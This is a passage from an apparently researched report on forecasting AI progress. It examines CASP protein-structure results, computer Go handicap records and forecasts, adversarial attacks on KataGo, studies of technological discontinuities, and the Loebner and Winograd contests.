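The refinement scores had been little help in testing the assumption. As groups built successful refinement steps into their ordinary programs, the starting models became better and harder to improve. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2019) had warned that refinement methods had to improve every round just to look as effective as before. Flat scores across rounds could mean either that refinement had reached its limit or that it had become standard practice.

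Older physical methods have since regained part of their role. In 2024, the groups with the best results on antibodies and on RNA combined these methods with versions of AlphaFold.

### Complexes, RNA and drug-like molecules

Most proteins work with other molecules. After 2020, CASP gave more weight to protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. In 2022 it added trial categories for RNA, small molecules that bind to proteins, and proteins with more than one shape.

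In their 2021 overview, the organisers named complexes as the likely next breakthrough. Progress between 2018 and 2020 had been small, but they noted that better models of the single chains would help and that neural networks had hardly been tried on complexes. They were right. In 2022, the score for contacts between chains, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls for both missed and invented contacts, almost doubled. By 2024 it averaged about 0.8, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026). They think accuracy can still improve, and the small gain since 2022 may partly reflect easier targets.

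How antibodies bind to other molecules remains difficult to predict. An antibody and the molecule it binds have not evolved together the way two parts of one protein have, so prediction methods have few paired mutations to learn from. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classifies five of the eight antibody targets from 2024 as difficult, because even models near the top 5% scored poorly on at least one of two standard measures.

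The methods have not yet carried over to RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that folds into shapes of its own, though CASP's organizers hoped they would. The 2024 round had 42 RNA targets, and almost every model was poor unless the entrant could find a template. Neural networks did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2026) suspect that the main reason is a shortage of training examples. The public archive of measured structures released only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024, and no other category has as much training data as single proteins.

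A forecaster in 2020 could have checked how much training data was available for each problem. Protein complexes and RNA both looked like natural next steps for neural networks, but researchers had far fewer RNA structures to train on. RNA may also be a harder problem.

Whether programs can place drug-like molecules accurately enough depends on the standard. Researchers who write these programs usually accept an average error of 2.5 ångströms in the positions of the molecule's atoms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2026) think that chemists choosing which compound to make next would want about 1 ångström. AlphaFold3, DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold2, had a median error just over 1 ångström in 2024, so about half of its results would meet the chemists' standard. The organisers ran it only for comparison, and it beat every participating group. However, the test was relatively easy, because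 pharmaceutical companies had supplied well-studied proteins and many of the compounds resembled known ones.

Predicting how strongly a molecule binds went much worse. The best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the measurements, meaning they put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving entrants the measured structures did not help, so errors in the predicted structures cannot have been the main obstacle.

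For single proteins, scores hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2026) see this as saturation, because most models were about as close to the measurements as experimental error allowed. The remaining low scores came mainly from very large proteins. Of the 21 units whose best model scored below 90, only three belonged to proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* lists other causes of low scores, including shortened chains, irregular local shapes, and proteins that change shape when they bind to a partner.

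### The 2026 round

The organisers of the latest round chose categories where neural networks had produced disappointing results, including antibodies, RNA and very large proteins. In a first stage, CASP (2026) also withheld the number of copies of each chain in a complex, which laboratories often do not know either. These choices make the round more useful to biologists, but they could lower the average score even if every program has improved. A fair comparison with 2024 will need targets of similar difficulty.

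The conference was due to open in Rome on 30 November 2026. That day, Xinhua reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had ranked first in several categories, including single proteins, antibody complexes and complexes overall. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of their models. The report gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it does not show whether the 2024 plateau has ended.

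Rankings can be a poor guide to accuracy. In 2024, one team ranked first for RNA-only complexes when the assessors counted its best submitted models. Its own paper, *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*, attributes this to a relative advantage in a category where every team's accuracy was low.

DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph (2026) writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely accomplished its task and that researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work.

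### What "solved" covered

In 2018, AlQuraishi wrote that protein structure prediction was not yet solved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2019) concluded from the same round that the new methods had essentially solved the prediction of a single protein's overall fold when enough related sequences were known. They used different standards for "solved", and several others are possible.

| Possible meaning of "solved" | Position |
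|---|---|
| Correct overall fold for most single proteins | Reached in 2018 |
| Accuracy close to experiment for most single proteins | Reached in 2020 |
| The same accuracy for protein complexes | Large advance in 2022, probably not reached by 2024 |
| All the main shapes of a protein that changes shape | Not reached by 2024; one highly accurate new shape among ten targets |
| The steps by which a chain folds | A separate problem, which AlphaFold2 does not solve |

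A 2016 forecast that researchers would "solve protein folding by 2020" could therefore have come true two years early, on time or not at all, depending on how "solve" was defined. Its resolution criteria would have needed to specify the kind of protein, the minimum score and the share of targets that had to reach it.

In 2020, AlQuraishi wrote that AlphaFold2 could predict ordinary single proteins to within 3 or 4 ångströms more than 90% of the time. That figure excludes proteins that need a metal atom or a partner to hold their shape, and it assumes that the program has related sequences to work from. AlQuraishi still called this a solution because most of the remaining cases had become engineering problems, which experts know how to approach even if the work is long. That has proved fairly accurate for complexes, but not so far for proteins with several shapes, which AlQuraishi had been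 less sure about.

The achievement was limited but immediately useful. During the 2020 round, experimenters used AlphaFold2's models to work out four structures from data they had already collected, and corrected a local error in a fifth. Unlike a driverless car, a predicted structure can go straight to researchers who know how to check it, and a wrong one wastes little more than time.

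## Computer Go: handicap matches against human players

Programmers judged Go programs by which people they could beat, because Go has no equivalent of the laboratory measurements that CASP's assessors compare predictions with. No program beat a professional without a handicap on a full-sized board until 2015, but observers could use handicaps to measure how far behind the programs were.

### Ranks and handicap stones

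In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and progress to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and the strongest amateurs reach 6 or 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller differences in skill between ranks.

Between amateurs, a difference of one rank is worth about one handicap stone. A 3-kyu player who meets a 1-dan player places three stones before the opponent's first move, which should make their chances roughly equal. In a game without a handicap, the player who moves second gets a few extra points, called *komi*.

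### The Ing Prize

Each year, the winner of the Ing foundation's tournament for programs played three young Taiwanese players, often trainee professionals, with a large handicap in the program's favor. A program that won two of the three games earned a prize, and the next challenge used a smaller handicap. According to Smart Games, the website of the Go programmer David Fotland, the top prize was about US$1.6 million. To win it, a program had to beat a leading professional in a best-of-seven match without a handicap by the end of 2000.

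Accounts of the handicaps differ by one stone. According to computer-go.info, which lists matches between programs and people from 1986 to 2017, the foundation called an 11-stone handicap "10 moves" because it counted the last stone as an ordinary first move.

| Stones | Foundation's "moves" | Prize in Taiwanese dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16 | 100,000 | Goliath won in 1991 |
| 15 | 14 | 150,000 | HandTalk won in 1995 |
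| 13 | 12 | 200,000 | HandTalk won in 1995 |
| 11 | 10 | 250,000 | HandTalk won in 1997 |
| 9 | 8 | 400,000 | Three programs lost 3–0, in 1998, 1999 and 2000 |
| 8 to 2 | 7 to 1 | 550,000 to 10 million | No program got this far |
| None, but no komi for the human | "First play" | 20 million | No program got this far |
| None | Even | 40 million | No program got this far |

The winning handicap fell by six stones in the six years to 1997. Ten of the foundation's moves then remained:

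**year of level play = 1997 + 10 moves ÷ 1 move a year = 2007**

The forecast was about nine years too early. In 2007 the best Go programs still could not beat good human players, according to *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue.

### Why the extrapolation failed

The young opponents varied in strength. HandTalk failed at 15 stones in 1993 against three 12-year-olds ranked 3 dan, then succeeded in 1995 against a nine-year-old and two ten-year-old champions. In 1999 the opponents were strong 6-dans. The difference between a 3-dan and a 6-dan is worth about three stones, or three years of progress at the old rate of one stone a year.

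Three games is also a very small sample. A program with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about 22% of the time. HandTalk lost all three games at 11 stones in 1996 and won two of three a year later, which could reflect progress or luck.

A more serious problem was that the children hardly knew the programs they were playing. In August 1998 Martin Müller, a 6-dan amateur and Go programmer, gave Fotland's program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won by six points (Müller 2001, *Two Representative Computer Go Games*). The same program won the Ing tournament a few months later. Most of its moves against Müller were reasonable, but it kept fighting a stronger opponent on even terms when slow, safe moves would have protected its lead.

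Needing 11 stones against a 6-dan suggests that a program is about 6 kyu, while needing more than 29 suggests that it is weaker than 24 kyu, which is close to a beginner. In 1998, HandTalk's successor, Goemate, also beat a ten-year-old girl with an official 1-dan rank without a handicap, according to computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998). The apparent strength of that year's leading programs therefore ranged from beginner to 1-dan, depending on who played them.

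Practice against a particular program greatly improved a player's results against it. Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, studied HandTalk's weaknesses over many games and then beat it while giving it a handicap of at least 17 stones. He played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that won prizes. Other early measurements are little more reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* quotes Fotland's warning that programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no proper ratings.

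Progress also slowed, even though processors kept doubling in speed every two years. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the best programs' algorithms could make little use of the extra speed. The Ing results up to 1997 had not shown this limit.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Chess programs look several moves ahead and score each resulting position, largely by counting pieces. Go has far more possible moves, and counting stones reveals little about who is winning. Around 2006, researchers found a way to avoid scoring positions. A program using *Monte Carlo tree search* finishes the game many times with random moves for both sides and records who wins.

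IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes the procedure, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

1. Follow the tree of moves examined so far to a promising position.
2. Play random legal moves from there to the end of the game.
3. Update the win rate of every position along the path.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

If move A leads to a win in 73% of the random games and move B in 54%, the program spends more time on A but keeps trying moves it has hardly tested. At the end it usually plays the move with the most wins, because a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 random games is a safer choice than one that won seven of ten.

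A faster computer can play more random games, so better hardware now made programs stronger. Programs soon began to beat professionals at ordinary handicaps. The table lists some of their wins over 8-dan and 9-dan professionals on the full board.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan | 7 stones (one win in four games) |
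| December 2011 | Zen | Meiko Tei, 9 dan | 6 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 5 stones, then 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9 dan | None |

Most of these results are single games, and the British Go Association doubts that the professionals always took them seriously. Other evidence also points to rapid progress up to 2012. On KGS, a website where people and programs play each other, Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. John Tromp, an amateur of 1 or 2 dan, beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 in a $1,000 challenge at the end of 2010 but lost 3–1 to Zen in a rerun just over a year later.

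After 2012 the handicap stayed at four stones for three years. A forecaster's answer therefore depended on when the forecast was made:

| Line drawn from August 2008 to | Stones gained per year | Level play expected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 1.4 | Early 2015 |
| March 2015 | 0.76 | Mid-2020 |

The first forecast was about a year too early and the second about four years too late, although the second forecaster had three more years of results.

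### AlphaGo's matches of 2015 and 2016

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0 without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 that March.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a program that combines tree search with two kinds of neural network. The *policy network* selects moves to consider, and the *value network* estimates who is winning. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself.

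The size of the jump under AI Impacts' formula depends on whether the past rate of progress includes the flat years from 2012 to 2015. At the 2008 to 2012 rate, four stones represented 2.9 years of progress. AlphaGo came four years after Zen's win over Takemiya, so it was about a year later than that rate predicted. At the slower 2008 to 2015 rate, four stones represented 5.3 years. AlphaGo came one year after DolBaram's win, so it was 4.3 years early. AlphaGo may have been stronger than Lee, so both calculations could slightly understate the jump.

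AlphaGo was far ahead of other programs. Eight days after the Lee match, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Koichi Kobayashi with three handicap stones, and Facebook's program DarkForest lost to him at the same handicap.

A warning came in December 2014, 15 months before the match with Lee, when Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network to predict professionals' moves. It beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games without looking ahead. The Chessprogramming wiki lists an MIT Technology Review article from that month with a headline describing neural networks as "set to thrash" the best human players. GNU Go was much weaker than Zen, so the result did not indicate when programs would beat the best humans, but it showed that a new method worked, and nobody had yet combined that method with the best search programs.

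Human players soon began receiving the handicap instead of giving it. In July 2016, amateurs of about 6 dan took two stones against the leading programs and lost five of six games. In 2026 the professional Shin Jin-seo took two stones against KataGo, a strong program that anyone can download, and won 2–1.

### The forecasts

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, gave the most pessimistic forecast to The New York Times in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* quotes his forecast. David Levy, who had won bets against chess computers, explains his forecast in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), an essay published the day before the Lee match began, includes forecasts from Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, and Michael Bowling, who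 works on game-playing AI. The last column compares each forecast with Lee's defeat in March 2016.

| Made in | Forecaster | Basis | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1994 | David Levy | Number of possible moves; experts cannot explain their judgement to programmers | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
| 1997 | Piet Hut | People could beat every program after a few months' practice | Perhaps 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
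| 1998 | Press page for the Ing contest | None given | Not before 2008 | None, but only a lower limit |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Growth in computing speed | By 2017 | None, but AlphaGo used a different method |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Past progress of Go programs | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | Judgement | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | Judgement | By 2020 at the latest | None, but only an upper limit |

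Hsu reasoned that a single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, that combining 480 of them would multiply the speed by another 100, and that ten years of progress in chips would multiply it by 100 again. The result would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue, which Hsu estimated was enough to search Go as deeply as Deep Blue had searched chess. Hsu's date was right, but AlphaGo succeeded through learned judgement and Monte Carlo search, which Hsu had not relied on. A reply published online, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, had already called Monte Carlo methods the most promising direction.

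Levy had earlier predicted, correctly, that no Go program would beat a professional in a match by 1994. The later forecast assumed that programmers would have to extract knowledge from expert players, who often cannot put it into words. AlphaGo avoided this problem by learning from records of expert players' games.

Brundage argues that the few forecasts based on data were not far off, while gut feelings deserved little trust. The record supports this only weakly. Yamashita's forecast succeeded, but it is the only one in the table that extends a progress curve for Go programs. Brundage also reported it after Fan Hui's defeat, when people had more reason to remember accurate forecasts than failed ones. An extrapolation of the Ing results in 1997 would have been off by nine years, more than Coulom's forecast was. Brundage concedes that Yamashita would probably have given a later date after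 the slowdown.

Predictions based on judgement were not always wrong either, since Bowling's limit held. The very large errors came from people who reasoned from the game's difficulty rather than from a trend, but seeing the trend did not guarantee a good guess. When Zen reached 5 dan, a player on the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* called the programs' progress stunning but still guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away.

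Expert opinion also changed before AlphaGo appeared. Jonathan Schaeffer, a specialist in game-playing programs, told IEEE Spectrum in 2014 that a win over the best players was plausible soon, though ten years earlier he had thought it would not happen in his lifetime. DeepMind's account is simpler, with Google Research's *AlphaGo* stating in 2016 that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, repeats that the win came a decade before many experts thought possible. Brundage knew of no systematic survey behind the claim, and mentions a gathering about a year earlier at which game AI specialists agreed that a company such as Google could speed up progress.

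### Hardware, data and team size

Brundage also thought people were overestimating the technical advance, because they were comparing a large company's program with the work of individuals and very small teams. AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, while DarkForest's had one or two. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, although DarkForest used up to 64 GPUs. AlphaGo had also learned from a large collection of human games.

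In DeepMind's own tests, extra hardware raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen.

Brundage extended the relationship between hardware and rating to the longer thinking time of the Lee match and got a rating close to Lee's, about 3,500. Brundage therefore gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. This forecast was more useful than any based on handicaps, but Brundage could make it only after DeepMind published its measurements, six weeks before the match.

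AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, allows a partial test of the argument. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules but no human games, as they describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It began with random moves and learned by playing itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. It played on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

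| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee | 48 specialised chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 60–0 against professionals online | 4 specialised chips | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days' training | 4 specialised chips | 5,185 |

Human games were therefore not needed to reach this level, though they may have helped DeepMind reach it by 2016. A network trained on human games was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day.

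The case for hardware is more mixed. Better algorithms more than made up for using a twelfth as many chips during play. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together, these changes made at least as much difference as the extra hardware did in 2016, although the test conditions differed.

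AlphaGo Zero still needed a great deal of computing power for training. It played 4.9 million games against itself in the three-day run, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If games averaged 200 moves, playing them one after another would have taken more than 12 years, so about 1,500 had to run at once. The team also remained large, with 17 authors on the paper.

Brundage's argument therefore holds up as an explanation of why AlphaGo arrived in 2016. But anyone who concluded from it that further progress would need ever more hardware during play would have been misled about what came next. Before 2016, a forecaster who followed only the published results was in effect predicting what small teams would achieve. Those results did not show when a company would put 15 or more specialists and a large computing cluster to work on Go.

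### How people and programs beat superhuman Go programs

According to Smithsonian magazine, The New York Times wrote in 1997 that a computer victory over a Go champion would show that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The programs that followed AlphaGo are far stronger than people in normal play, but they have weaknesses that human players do not.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that researchers trained solely to defeat KataGo. They play poorly by ordinary standards but lead KataGo into unusual positions that it misjudges. The original attacking program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. Amateurs can learn the strategy, and beginners can easily learn to defend against it. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

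KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

The researchers also tried to make KataGo more robust themselves, by training it through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist. The resulting program could beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of its games against it at a moderate search depth. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type used in language models, did not remove the weakness either.

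As of May 2024, developers had made the weakness harder to exploit but had not fixed it. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misread fights. These gains are in ordinary play, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested was still vulnerable, so the new design alone is unlikely to have solved the problem.

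## Why progress jumped in some contests and stalled in others

AlexNet, AlphaFold2 and AlphaGo were each less than six years ahead of the trend from the years just before them. Some other technologies have jumped centuries ahead of theirs. Five contests are too few to explain the difference, so studies that compare many more cases are a better starting point.

### Jumps in 38 technological trends

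AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers the size of ships, the span of bridges, the power of explosives and 18 other subjects. To find cases, AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions from social media, acquaintances and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the project also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers then looked for data and tested 38 trends.

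A jump counted as robust only if it clearly broke with an established trend, because a new result will often fall off a trend line drawn through a few scattered points.

Across 38 trends, the study found 88 jumps that put progress at least ten years ahead of trend. Of these, 39 were large (a hundred years or more), and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump.

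| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light source | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Contest scores most resemble the measurements in the third row. Six trends are too few to show that such measurements rarely jump, but the high rate of jumps for ships and towers probably does not apply to contests.

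Some records jumped because progress didn't count until it passed a threshold. In 1919, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic put the speed record for carrying a military load across that ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards this record until one could fly the whole way. Anyone who tracked the speed and range of aeroplanes, rather than the crossing record, could have seen the jump coming. Counting only the entrants that reached DARPA's finish line hid progress in the same way.

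The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster and fits the earlier ships well.

Only two of the subjects, ImageNet and chess, involved AI, and neither had a jump of ten years' progress. For chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump was four years' progress in 2008, when a strong new program joined the list and the association moved some programs to faster computers. Other rating lists rose sharply at about the same time without changing their hardware, so the new computers explain only part of the jump.

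### Objections to the study

AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that were likely to jump, so it treats its 32% as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Twelve of them, or 24%, seemed to have had a big jump. The essay assumes that a third of these would prove large and robust, which gives 8% of the sample.

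These figures rely on one person's judgement, mostly after reading the Wikipedia articles. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies and, according to its comment below the essay, had found jumps in only three. The essay rates nearly all eight as plausible big jumps.

Another commenter objects to measuring continuity at all, because almost any development looks gradual to somebody given enough hindsight and enough variables. The commenter thinks it matters more whether the development was sudden for the people who had to react to it. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol came at most a few years early by the handicap record, but few people outside computer Go had been following that record.

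A third commenter separates jumps in technology from jumps in spending, and classes AlphaGo as a jump in spending. The distinction helps forecasters because the evidence for rising budgets and computer purchases differs from the evidence for new ideas. The commenter estimates that a 10,000-fold increase in spending on one AI project would have equalled just under four years of growth at the rate of the time. AI Impacts would not count that as a substantial jump. Its formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, so even an enormous advance can look small in a fast-moving field.

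### From beginner to champion

The time programs take to rise from beginner to champion level also matters, because during those years people can see that they are getting close. AI Impacts estimates that this rise took about 49 years in chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), about 38 in English draughts (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020), more than 30 in Go, and only three in classifying photographs (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

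Both ends of the chess estimate are uncertain. The period begins in 1957 with a program rated at about 800, a figure from a graph whose sources the researchers could not find. It ends in 2006, when a program's rating passed the highest human rating. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts does not treat winning one match as proof that the program was the stronger player. Ending the period in 1997 would shorten it from 49 years to 40.

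The ImageNet estimate depends on even less evidence. The beginner's level comes from five people connected with AI Impacts who tried the test and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet was the first winner to pass that median, in 2012. The period begins in 2011 and lasts four years if the weakest of the five is the standard, but begins in 2014 and lasts one year if the strongest is.

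The upper ends of the human range are not comparable either. Chess programs had to outperform the best player in the world, while ImageNet programs had to outperform Andrej Karpathy, who had practised for about a day. Chess programs would presumably have taken far less than 49 years to go from a novice's level to that of someone with a day's practice. The three-year figure is therefore poor evidence that AI passes through the human range faster in vision than in games.

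### Five explanations compared

The table compares the five contests on five possible causes. The first three could cause jumps, a bottleneck could cause a stall, and rules could make progress look like it jumped or stalled when it didn't.

| Explanation | Fits | Fits partly | Does not fit | Visible beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method borrowed from another field | ImageNet, CASP, Go | RoboCup (walking learned in simulation), DARPA (learning to read terrain) | | The method was, often one or two years ahead, but not the size of its effect |
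| A well-funded outsider | CASP, Go, RoboCup | DARPA (driverless taxis, but not the race) | ImageNet in 2012 | Seldom before the outsider's first result |
| More data or computing power | ImageNet, Go | CASP, RoboCup | DARPA | Often, but DeepMind disclosed AlphaGo's hardware only six weeks before the Lee match |
| A bottleneck in hardware or cost | RoboCup | DARPA (taxis), ImageNet (chips for training) | CASP's single proteins, Go before 2006 | The bottleneck was, but not the date it would end |
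| Rules that hid or reset progress | RoboCup, DARPA | CASP, Go | ImageNet, apart from changes of category | Yes, in the published rules |

Borrowing methods that had already worked elsewhere is the explanation that fits the most contests. Neural networks won a traffic sign recognition contest a year before AlexNet won ImageNet, and one had learned to predict professional Go players' moves 15 months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. But borrowing did not always bring a jump. Neural networks, for example, did poorly at predicting RNA structures.

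A rich newcomer seems to explain the jumps in both CASP and Go, but the newcomer was DeepMind both times, so these are not fully independent cases. Facebook was also rich, yet its Go program, built by one or two people, still needed more than three handicap stones against a professional in the month that AlphaGo beat Lee. Google won ImageNet in 2014 and Microsoft won in 2015, but on a logarithmic scale each result was less than a year ahead of the pace since 2012. Money probably made the most difference where the existing teams were very small and nobody had yet combined the promising methods.

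The effects of computing power and method are hard to separate. Faster processors did little for Go programs until Monte Carlo search could use them, and a graphics chip alone did not put the Amsterdam team ahead in ImageNet in 2011. A forecaster who tracked only hardware would have expected progress too early in both contests.

Hardware bottlenecks explain slow progress in RoboCup better than they do in the other contests. They do not explain the failure of the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, since Sandstorm drove 7.4 miles that year and 132 miles the next with much the same hardware.

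Contest rules are the easiest cause of jumps and stalls to check and correct for. A forecaster can track miles per failure instead of the number of finishers, or running speed instead of the size of a football field. This works only if someone recorded those measurements, and RoboCup mostly has not.

### Software contests and physical ones

The three software contests produced the most famous breakthroughs, while RoboCup's humanoids remain far from their goal. Physical contests can still progress quickly, as the desert races did over 19 months. The common explanations for robot football's slower pace are that the problem is harder, that each trial costs more, and that too few teams are working on it.

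Trials take far more time and equipment in some contests than in others. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. If two robot teams played that many matches without breaks, each with two ten-minute halves, they would need about 186 years and would wear out a great many robots. The desert teams had a simpler task, because a vehicle could practise alone and its makers could revise the software every day.

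Simulation makes robot trials cheaper, and the results of 2025 and 2026 suggest that this helps. Teams increasingly use walking software trained in simulation, and their robots now move faster and get up by themselves after a fall. Several of the mistakes at RoboCup 2026, such as missing the referee's signal, involved perception, rules and other players, which are harder to simulate accurately than a robot's leg movements.

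The teams changed their robots at the same time, so this is not a clean test. B-Human's lopsided wins over teams with identical robots are more informative, because they show that the hardware was still hard to use well after a team had bought it.

The number of teams is the weakest explanation. ImageNet had 29 entries across all its tasks in 2012, but only one team used the winning method. RoboCup had 59 humanoid teams in 2026. AlphaGo's makers had a larger team than their rivals, and Booster Robotics likewise brought a company's engineers to a problem that university groups had been working on with small budgets.

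The evidence so far suggests that RoboCup started slowly mainly because trials were costly, but football against people may simply be a harder problem. The next few tournaments could help show which explanation is right. If most teams keep the same robots and continue to improve at the recent pace, they had probably lacked cheap practice. If they level off far below human play, the difficulty of the problem becomes the better explanation.

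### The Loebner Prize

Two contests outside the five produced almost no useful progress curve, although programs eventually did what the organisers wanted. One was the Loebner Prize, a yearly competition in which programs tried to pass as human in a typed conversation. Hugh Loebner founded it to run the test that the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950.

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first competition, held in 1991, at which Shieber was a referee. Ten judges talked with six programs and two people. The organisers knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test, so they limited each conversation to one topic and forbade judges to use "trickery or guile". The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsense counted as staying on topic. Five judges took the program for a person, and three took the human expert on Shakespeare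 for a computer.

One organiser concluded that the field had made little progress in the 25 years since the early chat program ELIZA. Shieber answers with an imaginary prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year for the greatest height. Someone wins the first contest with springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so the other entrants build bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that flight has hardly advanced, although researchers have learned a good deal about anatomy and how birds fly.

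In 1959, the founder of the Kremer Prize offered £5,000 for a human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight, and the prize stayed open until a team won it in 1977. The basic science already existed in 1959, but a team had to complete the course to win, not just do slightly better than the previous year's entrants.

In the Loebner Prize, the same programmer won four of the first five competitions. The program Mitsuku won for the fifth time in 2019, when the contest ended. The large language models that later passed the Turing test were not among the winners. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports the first study in which judges identified programs as human as often as they did real people. By then, the 10 to 20 years in which the 1991 organisers had forecast that a system would pass were long over. Their contest could not have corrected the forecast, because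 almost all the entrants were amateurs and their results were little evidence of what language researchers were achieving elsewhere.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether systems can work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, ran as a competition only once. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six systems attempted 60 preliminary problems in 2016 and that the best scored 58%. If every problem had offered two answers, the best of six systems guessing at random would have done at least that well about half the time.

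Most entrants had hand-coded the specific knowledge that the published examples required, and that knowledge was no use on new examples. Researchers solved the problem by training language models on large amounts of ordinary text, then tested them on the published schemas.

| Date | Best accuracy on the published schemas |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 57.1%, the first result better than chance |
| May 2019 | 72.5% |
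| November 2019 | 90.1% |

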